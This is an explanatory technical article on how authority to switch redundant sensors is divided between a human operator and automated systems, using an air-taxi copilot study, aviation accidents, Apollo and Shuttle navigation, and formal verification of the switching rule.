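# Who Decides Which Sensor to Trust: Sharing Authority Between a Human Operator and an Automated System

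## What is being decided when a person and a machine disagree about a sensor?

Aircraft and many other machines carry several sensors that measure the same quantity, so that if one fails another can take over. Software compares their readings. When one sensor's reading differs from the others, the software can alert the operator and propose switching to a different sensor. The operator is the person responsible for the system, such as a pilot, driver, controller or clinician, and may agree, refuse or say nothing. Authority is the right to make or block the switch.

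*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight simulator trial of a software copilot in an air taxi flying among tall buildings. The aircraft can get its position from a satellite receiver (GPS), a laser scanner (lidar) or an inertial unit, which works out position from the aircraft's accelerations and rotations. Buildings block and reflect satellite signals, so the GPS position drifts away from the laser and inertial positions, which still agree with each other. The software flags the GPS as unreliable, computes a position from the other two sensors and shows it to the pilot. The pilot can acknowledge that the GPS is wrong or reject the finding.

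In the copilot's design, a pilot who agrees that the active sensor (the one whose readings the system is using now) is unreliable also gives permission to replace it. If the software has recommended a replacement, the system then switches to that sensor. But a pilot might accept that the GPS position is half a street out and still trust it more than a laser scanner in heavy rain, or might want the inertial unit when the software recommends the laser. The pilot can't express either view by answering only "agree" or "disagree".

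### Four powers

Changing sensors involves four powers: detecting the fault, proposing a change, approving it and carrying it out. In the air taxi, the software has all of them except approval, which belongs to the pilot. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the pilot as the final decision-maker, but over sensors the pilot has only a veto, because their formal model gives the pilot no way to choose a sensor that the software has not recommended. Their second scenario divides the work differently. The pilot notices a damaged vehicle blocking the landing pad and calls off the landing. The software then calculates routes to other sites and presents the best one. The pilot can accept it or ask for the alternatives and choose among them.

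A design can be good at detecting faulty sensors but bad at proposing replacements. The copilot program's detection worked, but when the same researchers compared the program with its specification, they found that it recommended a replacement sensor without first checking that the replacement was reliable. A pilot who rightly believed the warning about the GPS could have approved a switch to a worse sensor.

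In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) give a formal definition of authority in which one agent has authority over a resource, relative to another agent, if it can control the resource to the other's detriment. The weakest form is access, which lets an agent use the resource. Pre-emption lets it take the resource from the other agent when needed, and a control guarantee lets it keep the resource even if the other agent tries to take it back. When one agent gains authority, the other loses some. Here, the resource is the choice of active sensor. If the pilot and the software can both pre-empt, each can reverse the other's choice indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais consider inefficient or even dangerous. Requiring the pilot's agreement before the software switches sensors prevents this, because the software can then no longer pre-empt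 the pilot's choice.

Authority also differs from autonomy. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) calls automation autonomous if it carries out many operations after a single early instruction, and uses "authority" only for functions that the operator cannot override. Its example is the Airbus A320, whose flight computers keep the aircraft within set limits that the pilot can exceed only by switching some of those computers off. The crew of an MD-11 airliner, by contrast, can override its limits. By these definitions, the air-taxi copilot is fairly autonomous because it compares three sensors and computes positions unprompted, but it has no authority over which sensor the aircraft uses.

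### Consent, exception and full automation

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of NASA guidelines, described the main ways of dividing approval from execution. Under management by consent, the automation works towards goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. For instance, the A320 will not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation performs every action the mission requires unless the pilot objects. Flight management computers fly whole programmed routes this way. Under autonomous operation, the remaining category, the system follows its designers' instructions and needs no attention from the crew. The MD-11, for example, can detect failures in its own subsystems and reconfigure them in response.

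A survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, uses the term full automation for the last of these. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and most often gave control as the reason.

The strategies differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing. Silence blocks the change under consent, allows it under exception, and makes no difference under full automation. Billings noted that one could stretch "consent" to cover even the yaw damper, which steadies an aircraft's nose, because pilots of older aircraft could disable it. But a device that runs until somebody turns it off is running by exception. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extends the air-taxi copilot so that it can switch sensors by itself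 if the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds. This time-out moves the design from consent towards exception, although the pilot's buttons stay the same.

Billings insisted that consent must be informed, but warned that nobody yet knew how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. A pilot who presses "agree" by habit is not exercising the authority they formally have.

### Levels and stages

Engineers usually place these strategies on a ten-level scale derived from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviews the remote control of underwater vehicles, their manipulators and their sensors. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, interprets the scale as mainly describing who may make the final decision. The version below follows the wording that the National Research Council and Cummings reproduce, and matches the strategies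 to its levels.

| Level | Who does what | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and acts without help | Manual operation |
| 2–4 | The computer lists options (2), narrows them to a few (3) or suggests one (4) | Advice only |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Management by consent |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Management by exception |
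| 7–9 | The computer acts, then informs the human always (7), on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | Full automation |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the human | Full automation |

The original air-taxi copilot is at level 5. Its successor also behaves as a level 5 system when the pilot answers promptly, but comes close to level 6 when the pilot does not.

The scale is an imperfect fit. It does not record whether the operator can undo an action, and a sensor change that the pilot can reverse with one touch is milder than one the pilot can only read about. Tessier and Dehais object that such scales fix each agent's role at a given level and offer no rules for moving between levels, so they are poorly suited to the variety of situations in a real mission. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) cautions that the levels are qualitative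 and relative, so level 6 is not twice as automated as level 3.

A single number also cannot show that a system may be highly automated in some respects and hardly at all in others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their model has four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In the air taxi, the sensors acquire the positions and the software compares them without the pilot's help, so the first two stages are almost wholly automatic, as is the last. The pilot takes part only in the third stage, choosing an action, which includes both proposal and approval.

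Sensor choice still doesn't fit neatly into the division between information and decision. The National Research Council's 1998 volume, which had already made that division, listed the cross-checking of sensors under the acquisition of information. By that classification, changing a sensor is a routine task that few people would object to automating. But the same volume advised that tasks with uncertain and risky consequences should stay at the lower levels of decision automation. Passing an aircraft from one controller to another has predictable results, but the result of sending an instruction to a pilot is uncertain because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong. Replacing the source of an aircraft's position belongs with the uncertain, risky tasks whenever there is real doubt about which source is right.

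The preference for consent is based on the principle of human-centred automation, which Billings defined as automation designed to cooperate with human operators to achieve stated objectives. The operator is ultimately responsible for safety and must therefore be in command. To be in command, the operator must be involved, informed and able to monitor systems that behave predictably.

Billings accepted that some tasks are too urgent for a person to perform well and must be left to the machine, and he wanted the pilot and the automation to monitor each other. Bhattacharyya and colleagues took their version of the principle from airline crew training, in which the captain listens to the other crew members and then decides.

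### Four outcomes

Once the software declares the active sensor unreliable, the result depends on whether the sensor is actually faulty and how the operator responds. The table assumes that the system acts only with the operator's consent.

| | Operator agrees with the alert | Operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor faulty** | Correct: the system leaves the bad sensor | Wrong: the system goes on using false readings |
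| **Sensor sound** | Wrong: the system gives up good readings for others that may be worse | Correct: the system keeps the good sensor |

In the upper right cell, the operator has overridden a true alert. The aircraft continues to navigate from a false position, and the operator has less reason to look at the sensor again because they have already judged it good. In the lower left cell, the operator has accepted a false alert. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency behind this error, which is to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

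The harm in that cell varies a good deal. If all the sensors are sound and the software was merely too sensitive, switching does little harm, because the replacement is about as good as the original. Switching is dangerous when the alert arose because the other sensors were wrong. Two sensors that err together can make a sound third one look faulty, and if the operator agrees, the system switches from a true reading to a false one.

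Whether an operator should agree with an alert that a sensor is faulty depends on the probability *p* that the alert is right, the expected harm *F* of keeping a faulty sensor and the expected harm *S* of abandoning a sound one. Agreeing does less expected harm when *pF* > (1 − *p*)*S*. If the two harms are equal, the operator should agree whenever the alert is more likely right than wrong. If *S* is four times *F*, the alert must be more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Operators in flight rarely know any of these quantities, and always agreeing or always refusing only determines which of the two errors they risk.

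The table leaves out misses, in which a real fault triggers no alert, so the operator has nothing to respond to. It also leaves out the condition of the recommended sensor, and an operator who correctly agrees that the GPS has failed can still end up with a bad replacement.

### Why a sensor is a special case

Choosing the wrong sensor corrupts the information that the person or the machine would use to notice the mistake. Most other decisions they share leave the evidence intact. If air-taxi software proposes a landing site with a vehicle parked on it, the pilot can look down and see the vehicle. In the blocked-landing scenario, the software reminds the pilot of the position it has taken to be correct, the pilot acknowledges it, and the software plans routes to other landing sites. If that position is false, the routes start from the wrong place, but they still agree with the map because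 both depend on the same error.

Displays can make this worse, because an electronic map draws a false position with the same sharp symbol as a true one. Billings cited American and British incident reports in which an aircraft's apparent position was wrong, and remarked that the clarity and seeming precision of electronic maps "can be seductive". These maps also make the raw data behind the symbol harder to judge, so designers had to add special display elements to let pilots judge it.

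Cummings argues that a routine control task is a good candidate for automation when uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. A dispute about a sensor puts both conditions in doubt, which weakens the usual reasons for trusting the machine. But the human is not necessarily better placed to decide. Cummings cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which ice caused the air-data system to give false information and the pilots could not cope with the resulting uncertainty.

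Whether anyone can recover from a wrong choice therefore depends on information that does not come from the active sensor. The air-taxi copilot keeps comparing all three positions whichever one is in use, and the later version by Ganeriwala and colleagues marks each of them separately on the pilot's map. In clear weather the pilot can also look out of the window. At night or in cloud the pilot loses that check, and if two of the three sensors have gone wrong together, the only remaining evidence of the error may be the reading that the pilot and the software have both rejected.

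## How does a machine judge that a sensor is wrong?

Because software that monitors sensors has no true value to check them against, it can only compare their readings with one another or with calculated expected values. Either comparison shows only whether the values agree. To conclude that a particular sensor is faulty, the software also needs an assumption about how sensors fail.

### Two sensors and three

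Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor has it. If two reported positions are 60 metres apart, at least one is wrong, but the gap is the same whichever it is. The Boeing 737-800 airliner has two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the forward fuselage that line up with the airflow. They measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which aircraft use to detect an approaching stall. According to French investigators quoted in Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, the message "AOA DISAGREE" appears on both pilots' displays if the left and right values differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds. The message does not identify the faulty side. Software that uses a single sensor, as on the Boeing 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes, cannot make this comparison.

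The ten-second condition reduces false alerts. Suppose two healthy position sensors have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 metres each. The difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7 metres, and exceeds 15 metres in roughly 3 per cent of comparisons. Without the condition, software that compared the readings several times a second could give a false alert every few seconds. Waiting for the difference to persist avoids most of these false alerts but delays true ones. A wider threshold also avoids false alerts but misses smaller real errors.

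When two sensors disagree, their past readings sometimes show which one is at fault. After sensors on a Transavia 737-800 disagreed on airspeed, altitude and angle of attack in February 2018, investigators went back through the aircraft's recorded data. According to AeroInside's *Transavia France B738 at Paris on Feb 8th 2018*, the right angle-of-attack vane's readings had been changing in longer and longer steps, while the left vane's varied much more freely. The first signs appeared in March 2015, a few weeks after the aircraft was delivered.

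A third sensor makes a vote possible. Under majority voting, the software looks for two readings that match within a set tolerance and rejects the third if it does not match. Under middle-value selection, it puts the three readings in order and uses the middle one. If only one sensor is faulty, the middle value either comes from a sound sensor or lies between two sound readings, so its error cannot exceed the larger error of the two sound sensors. Middle-value selection needs no threshold and never has to declare a sensor faulty, so the operator has nothing to approve. Both methods assume that most of the sensors are right.

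### The air taxi's pairwise test

The air-taxi copilot built by Bhattacharyya and colleagues uses one of its three sensors at a time, so it has to judge whether each one is reliable. It counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is within set horizontal and vertical distances of the position reported by at least one other sensor. Both thresholds vary with the aircraft's height above the ground.

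Under this rule, there can never be exactly one reliable sensor. A sensor counts as reliable only if its position is within the thresholds of another sensor's, and distance is the same in both directions. If the GPS counts as reliable because its position is close enough to the laser scanner's, the laser scanner must count as reliable too. The number of reliable sensors is therefore always zero, two or three. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved for each sensor in turn that it cannot be the only reliable one, using AGREE, a tool that checks whether a system's requirements follow from those of its components. The argument holds only if both comparisons use the same thresholds. If each comparison took its thresholds from a different sensor's estimate of height, the GPS could pass against the laser while the laser failed against the GPS.

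Suppose the test compares positions along a single line, with a threshold of 15 metres. The GPS reads 100 metres, the laser scanner 40 and the inertial unit 48. The GPS reading fails because it is 60 metres from the laser reading and 52 from the inertial reading. The laser and inertial readings both pass because they are only 8 metres apart.

If three sensors read 40, 52 and 64 metres, each neighbouring pair differs by 12 metres and all three sensors pass, although the lowest and highest readings differ by 24 metres. Switching from the sensor that reads 40 to the one that reads 64 would move the aircraft's calculated position by more than the threshold, even though the test found no fault in either sensor.

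Two unrelated faults can make the test reject all three sensors, including the correct one. If the true position is 60 metres and the readings are 20, 60 and 110, every pair of readings differs by more than 15 metres, so all three fail. Middle-value selection would have used the reading of 60.

If the readings are again 100, 40 and 48 but the true position is 100, the test gives the same result because the gaps between the readings haven't changed. It rejects the GPS, which is the only correct sensor, and passes the two that are wrong. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help, because all three sensors pass at 52 metres or more, all three fail below 8 metres, and only the GPS fails in between.

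Ganeriwala and colleagues replaced the single threshold with four ranges of discrepancy in their 2025 version of the copilot. The software never gives an alert in the normal range and always gives one in the highest, the safety range. In the two ranges between, it learns from the pilot's answers, separately for each sensor. It becomes more likely to give alerts similar to those the pilot agrees with and less likely to give ones similar to those the pilot rejects. In the learning trials, a script played the pilot, and the software gained a point when its decision matched the scripted preference and lost one otherwise. The score therefore measured agreement with the pilot, not whether the sensor was wrong. A pilot who kept rejecting correct alerts in the middle ranges would train the software to stop giving them.

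### A calculation in place of a sensor

Software can check a sensor against a model of the vehicle instead of another sensor. An air taxi flying at 30 metres per second cannot move 80 metres in one second, so if its GPS position jumps that far, the software can reject the GPS without using the laser scanner. A GPS position that drifts by a metre per second would pass this check.

For angle of attack, the model comes from the physics of lift. Below the stall, to a good approximation,

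*nW* = ½*ρV*²*Sa*(*α* − *α*₀),

where *W* is the aircraft's weight, *n* the load factor (lift divided by weight, which is 1 in level flight), *ρ* the air density, *V* the airspeed, *S* the wing area, *α* the angle of attack, *α*₀ the angle at which the wing produces no lift, and *a* the rate at which lift increases with angle. Given the other quantities, software can solve for *α* and compare the answer with the vane's reading. If an aircraft slows from 200 knots to 100 in level flight with its flaps unchanged, *α* − *α*₀ must quadruple. A vane whose reading has stayed the same is wrong, however many other vanes match it.

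A machine can check a sensor by comparing its reading with a value predicted from other data, a method engineers call analytical redundancy. Errors in those data carry over into the prediction, so a false airspeed or a wrong weight can make a working angle-of-attack vane look faulty.

### When sensors fail together

Voting works because independent faults rarely coincide. If each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three flights in a million, and even then they would seldom give the same wrong reading. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several sensors wrong in the same way at the same time. If such failures occur on ten flights in a million, voting detects none of them.

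The patent text in longform.social's *Fault Detection, Exclusion, Isolation, and Re-Configuration of Navigation Sensors* (2025) bases redundancy on independent measurements from different physical sensor units. But separate units can still depend on the same outside information. According to the European Space Agency project *GNSS/non-GNSS Sensor Fusion for Resilience*, an inertial unit needs to be given a starting point, and a laser scanner needs a terrain database. If the air taxi's inertial unit took its starting point from the laser scanner, and the terrain database was about 60 metres out, the two sensors would agree on the wrong position.

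Comparing sensors can still reveal errors that share a cause. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that blocked drain holes had let water corrupt all three airspeed measurements on an A320 near Perth in 2015. The errors occurred at various times, and the aircraft's systems detected them, but the crew did not.

The comparison failed on XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast on 27 November 2008. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems before its return to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, traced the fault to three days earlier, when somebody rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the angle-of-attack sensors (findings reproduced in Albright, 2016). Water got into two of the three sensors and froze inside them. The Flight Safety Foundation's account of the accident explains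 that heaters warm the vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies.

BEA's *Information Sheet I* places the failure in level flight at about 32,000 feet. The two vanes stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Those were normal angles for cruising flight, so both readings were still right. Both became wrong later, when the aircraft slowed and its true angle of attack rose. The monitoring system did not warn the crew because the vanes had stuck at almost the same time and at almost the same angle.

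About 40 minutes later, at roughly 3,000 feet, the captain slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the automatic protection that prevents an A320 from stalling. Both the protection and the limit speeds on the pilots' displays depended on angle of attack. The BEA found that, with the vanes stuck, the displayed limits were too low and proportional to the current airspeed, so they fell as the aircraft slowed. The protection never activated. At 99 knots the third sensor, which still worked, triggered a stall warning. The crew then lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the warning began. All seven people on board died.

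A different kind of check had detected the fault. One set of computers estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. By the lift formula, an angle reading that is too small for the speed gives a weight estimate that is too low. The two weights disagreed, and a cockpit screen displayed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, but the crew did not notice it.

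The BEA blamed the crew's improvised demonstration as well as the frozen vanes. Airbus specifies 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew attempted it far lower and did not call out the minimum speeds at which they should have stopped.

Six years later, the same fault pushed an aircraft's nose down instead. Two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on an Airbus A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao in November 2014 with 109 people on board. The German investigators' interim report, BFU (2015), describes how the flight computers compare the sensors. They average the three angles of attack and reject any that differs from the average by more than a set amount. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both pass, the computers use only those two. If those two have frozen at the same value and the true angle differs from it by *d*, the average is *d*/3 from the frozen readings and 2*d*/3 from the correct one,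 so the correct sensor always reaches the rejection limit first.

The A321's stall protection activates at a lower angle of attack as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the aircraft accelerated, that angle dropped below the frozen readings. The protection pushed the nose down, and the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the protection took effect, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only correct one. The captain had to keep pulling back on the sidestick to stay level.

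Later remedies addressed both the faulty sensors and the way the computers compare them. A US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors on the A320 family. An anonymous exchange on a pilots' forum, Rocket3837 and Fursty Ferret (2023), describes newer flight-control software that checks each vane against the load factor and can reject two that have frozen at similar angles. The European regulator, EASA, has allowed operators to remove the emergency procedure for this fault from the flight manual for aircraft with certain combinations of sensors and flight computers. This is consistent with the forum's account but does not confirm it.

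### What an operator may know

The A321's crew recovered with the help of information the vote did not use. They confirmed that the airspeed was right by comparing pitch and engine power with the values in their handbook, which is a model-based check done by hand. They could also feel that level flight required a constant pull on the sidestick.

Even so, the fault took almost an hour to find. A failure message pointed to sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested looking up the three angles and, if necessary, switching off that sensor's air-data unit. The crew switched it off, saw no change and switched it back on. After reviewing the angles, the technicians concluded that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen and were giving too high a value. The crew then switched off unit 2. This put the flight controls into a mode without the stall protection, and the crew no longer had to pull on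 the sidestick.

An air-taxi pilot may know that the GPS always drifts beside a particular tower, or that the river is on the left when the map shows it on the right. Maintenance history also matters, because two matching readings are weaker evidence if a single event could have disturbed both sensors. The crew of Flight 888T did not know that their angle-of-attack vanes had stuck, and they did not normally use angle of attack to fly.

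## How can a system be built to change sensors only when the operator agrees?

The computer in the Apollo lunar module used its landing radar only after the crew had checked the radar's readings and agreed to their use. The computer tracked the lander's height and speed by adding up the accelerations that an inertial unit measured. Small errors accumulate in such a sum, so the lander also carried the radar, which measured height and speed relative to the ground. The crew checked the radar's readings first because a false one could have spoiled a sound calculation.

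Eyles describes the steps in *LGC-Astronaut Interfaces During Landing*. Once the lander had turned its windows upwards, the crew keyed in the command Verb 57, and the computer displayed the difference between the height measured by the radar and its own calculated height. If the difference looked reasonable, the crew pressed PROCEED and the computer began using the radar data to correct its calculation. The displayed difference then shrank towards zero. The crew could stop the corrections by pressing ENTER at that point, or by keying in Verb 58 later in the descent.

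Mission planners set limits on how far the radar's altitude could differ from the computer's. According to NASA's account of the first two landings, the dangerous case was a lander that was higher than its computer had calculated. Once the radar corrected the computer's altitude, the guidance would steer steeply down to regain the planned path. If the crew then had to abort, the ascent engine might not stop the descent before the lander hit the surface. The crew and the flight controllers therefore both checked the difference against a limit before the computer used the radar data. If it was over the limit, they would leave the radar data out and abort the landing.

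On Apollo 11, the crew enabled the radar's corrections to the computer after the radar had been giving good data for 54 seconds. Ragsdale writes in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* that the computer's estimate of forward speed was off by about 30 feet per second until the radar corrected it at a height of around 30,000 feet.

The crew had to compare the heights before pressing PROCEED, because the comparison was much less useful afterwards. The computer would then move its height towards the radar's, so the difference on the display would shrink even if the radar height was false. The decision was less drastic than the air-taxi pilot's in that the radar only corrected the inertial calculation, so the computer went on using the inertial unit whatever the crew decided.

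### The Space Shuttle's navigation controls

Goodman and Propst's *Operational Use of GPS Navigation for Space Shuttle Entry* describes a similar control that the Shuttle's crew had over satellite navigation. The Shuttle originally used TACAN, a system of radio beacons that give distance and bearing, and NASA later added GPS receivers to replace it. The software first checked the quality of each GPS position by checking the receiver's estimate of its accuracy and comparing the position with the receiver's previous one, carried forward in time. On the one Shuttle with three receivers, it also compared the three receivers' positions with each other.

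The crew could then bring GPS into the navigation in two ways. They could let the software replace the Shuttle's calculated position with the GPS position at regular intervals, provided that the two were within a set tolerance of each other. Or they could "force" the GPS position in, which skipped that comparison. The tolerance kept out a bad GPS position when the Shuttle's own calculation was good, but it would also keep out a correct one if the calculation had drifted badly, so the crew needed the force command for that case.

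During re-entry, the crew used GPS only after ground radar had confirmed it. On a flight in December 2006, radar confirmed GPS at 142,000 feet, and the crew began using it for navigation 22 seconds later, at 137,000 feet. This removed errors of about 4,000 feet vertically and 2,000 feet sideways.

Ground radar could also help show which sensors were faulty when the Shuttle's own software might get it wrong. *Research and Development for Onboard Navigation (ONAV) Ground Based Expert/Trainer System* (Bochsler, 1988) set out rules for a program to advise flight controllers, partly on the Shuttle's three TACAN units. The program would compare each unit with the radar when radar tracking was good, and otherwise compare the units with each other. If two units were faulty, the onboard software might reject the sound one. The program would then suggest that the crew switch off the two faulty units.

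Before confirming any such suggestion, the program had to predict the result. It would consider up to seven combinations of units to switch off, including none. It would rule out any that left the Shuttle without distance readings, or with two units that disagreed and no way to choose between them. From the rest, it would choose the combination with the smallest predicted error in the Shuttle's position.

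### The air taxi's switching rule

Bhattacharyya and colleagues reduced the pilot's approval to one rule. The active sensor stays the same unless the software has recommended a replacement and the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable. Their model divides time into steps, and the rule uses the recommendation from the step before. If *a*ₜ is the active sensor at step *t*, *r*ₜ the recommended sensor and *h*ₜ the pilot's answer about the sensor that was active at the previous step, then

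*a*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ if *r*ₜ₋₁ exists and *h*ₜ = agree,

*a*ₜ = *a*ₜ₋₁ otherwise.

While the active sensor is reliable, the software recommends keeping it. Suppose the GPS is active and fails at step 2. The pilot in the model answers an alert one step later, so the answer comes at step 3.

| Step | Reliable sensors | Recommended sensor | Pilot's answer | Active sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | GPS | None | GPS |
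| 2 | Laser, inertial | Laser | None | GPS |
| 3, if the pilot agrees | Laser, inertial | Laser | Agree | Laser |
| 3, if the pilot disagrees | Laser, inertial | Laser | Disagree | GPS |

A refusal lasts only one step. The GPS is still unreliable at step 3, so the pilot in the model must answer again at step 4, and if the pilot agrees then, the aircraft will switch to the laser scanner.

Because the rule uses the previous step's recommendation, it can select a sensor that has just failed. Suppose an aircraft is hovering and the threshold is 15 metres, as in the earlier example. At step 2 the GPS reads 100 metres, the laser 40 and the inertial unit 48, so the software flags the GPS and recommends the laser. At step 3 the GPS recovers and reads 50, the inertial unit still reads 48, and the laser drops to 5. The pilot, answering the alert from step 2, agrees that the GPS is unreliable. The system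 then switches from the GPS to the laser, even though the laser is now the only sensor that fails the test.

In the model, the pilot can correct this one step later by agreeing that the laser is unreliable. In flight, the aircraft would use the bad reading until the pilot noticed and answered a second alert. To prevent the switch, the system should change sensors only if the pilot agrees and the recommended sensor is still reliable when the pilot's answer arrives. If it isn't, the software should withdraw the recommendation and ask again.

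### Contracts and model checking

Simulator trials can only show that a rule works in the situations tested. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used assume-guarantee contracts to cover every situation their model allows. A contract describes a component, such as a sensor or a program, without describing how it works inside. The assumption is a condition on the component's inputs, and the guarantee is a condition its outputs meet as long as the assumption holds.

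Marcantonio and Tonetta (2014), in *RedundantSensors*, give a small example with no human in it. Their component measures one quantity with two sensors. Its contract guarantees a reliable output even if sensors fail, but only under assumptions about when failures occur and how the measured quantity varies. If those assumptions are false, the component may produce any output without breaking the contract.

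Contracts let engineers reason about a large system one layer at a time. For the air taxi, the AGREE tool has to establish that

*G*(pilot) and *G*(software) and *G*(sensors) imply *P*,

where each *G* is a component's guarantees and *P* is the property wanted of the whole system. If the implication holds, any program that meets the software's contract can take the place of any other without a new proof. But the result is conditional, and if one component breaks its contract, *P* may be false.

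The pilot is also a component of the system and has a contract. Under it, the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" about a sensor if the software flagged that sensor as unreliable one step earlier, and gives no answer otherwise. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose requirements on a person, so they treat the contract as a description of expected behaviour, which researchers can test with real pilots in a simulator. The display can enforce some of the contract by disabling buttons, such as the one for calling off a landing when the aircraft isn't landing, but it cannot make the pilot press a button.

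AGREE passes the logical problem to a model checker, a program that determines whether any sequence of events allowed by the model breaks a property. If positions and heights are left out, the air taxi's switching rule covers few enough situations to count. The pairwise test allows five combinations of reliable sensors: none, all three or any of the three pairs. There are three possible active sensors, four possible recommendations (including none) and three possible answers from the pilot (including silence), for a total of at most 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 180 situations.

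A simple model checker starts from the situations in which a flight can begin and follows every change the rules allow, until it finds no new situations. If the property holds in all of them, it holds on every possible flight in the model. If it fails in one, the checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of events leading to the failure. Positions and heights can take infinitely many values, so the checker cannot list every situation. Instead, it represents sets of situations as formulas and uses a solver to determine whether any situation can satisfy them.

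### The nine properties

Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved nine properties of the pilot and software working together:

1. The operator responds to the software's alerts about unreliable sensors.
2. Sensor 1, the GPS, cannot be the only reliable sensor.
3. Sensor 2, the laser scanner, cannot be the only reliable sensor.
4. Sensor 3, the inertial unit, cannot be the only reliable sensor.
5. Unless the active sensor becomes unreliable, it is also the recommended sensor.
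6. If the operator agrees that the active sensor is unreliable and the software has recommended another, the recommended sensor becomes active.
7. If the operator disagrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the active sensor does not change.
8. If the active sensor is unreliable, then the pilot disagreed with the software, or the sensor became unreliable at this step, or no reliable sensor was available at the previous step.
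9. The active sensor is one of the sensors on board.

Property 7 protects the pilot's veto. It follows from the switching rule, because the system changes sensors only on "agree". Property 6 requires the system to act on the pilot's agreement, even when that means making the bad switch in the example above, where the laser failed just after the software had recommended it. Property 8 does not rule that switch out, because the laser became unreliable at that very step.

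Property 8 limits how long the aircraft can keep using a bad sensor. If the active sensor is unreliable now and was already unreliable one step ago, when a reliable sensor was available, the pilot must have disagreed with a recommendation to replace it. The proof depends on the pilot answering. If the system had only just switched to this sensor, the software would have recommended an unreliable sensor, which its contract forbids. So the sensor was already active, and the software had flagged it and recommended a reliable replacement. The pilot's contract requires an answer, and agreement would have made the replacement active, so the pilot must have disagreed.

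The argument fails if the pilot says nothing. The bad sensor then stays active although the pilot hasn't disagreed, and Ganeriwala and colleagues later found that property 8 fails in this case. Property 1 doesn't rule out a silent pilot, because it only restates the pilot's contract, in which the researchers already assumed that the pilot responds.

### Checking the program

The contract proof does not show whether the copilot program meets the software's contract. The program is a set of if-then rules written in Soar, a system for modelling human reasoning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a translator that converts those rules into a model for nuXmv, another model checker. The model alternates between finding which rules apply and carrying out the one it selects.

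They ran 24 queries for the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing, each testing one property. The longest sensor query ran for 67 steps and the longest landing query for 140. Some queries tested whether the program could ever reach a certain state, such as an altitude above 10,000. Others tested whether a limit always held, such as a throttle setting no higher than 1.0, or whether an event led to the required response, such as flagging the GPS once its error exceeded the allowed amount.

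The program passed the query closest to the switching rule, which tested whether it selects no replacement sensor until a sensor's error is over the limit and the pilot agrees. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say the query captures the rule's intent but does not match it perfectly. The mismatch is significant because "A until B" in nuXmv's logic places no condition on what happens after B. The query therefore covers only the first change of sensor, and a program that later switched back to the GPS without asking the pilot could still pass.

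"A until B" is also false if B never happens. A flight on which the pilot rejected every alert would fail the query, so for the program to pass, every run in the translated model must have reached an agreed switch. A better query would require, at every step, that the sensor in use changes only if the pilot has just agreed. It would cover later switches as well as flights on which the pilot always refuses.

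The proofs, queries and simulator runs exposed nine errors.

| | Where the error was | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program | It had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because separate interface software was handling the answer |
| 2 | Program | Its throttle rules covered settings below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle went past its maximum |
| 3 | Program | It missed the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
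| 4 | Translator | It translated an internal Soar marker that did not need translating |
| 5 | Program | It did not reset the "abort landing" signal after dealing with it |
| 6 | Translator | It treated some variables as whole numbers although the program used them as decimals |
| 7 | Software requirements | Misplaced brackets changed the order of operations in selecting the recommended sensor |
| 8 | Pilot's contract | The choice of landing site came one step after the options were ready |
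| 9 | Program | It did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it |

Several of these errors directly affect consent. The first meant that the copilot program did not itself process the pilot's answer, even though the whole design depends on that answer. The seventh was in the requirements, so a program that followed them exactly would have reproduced it.

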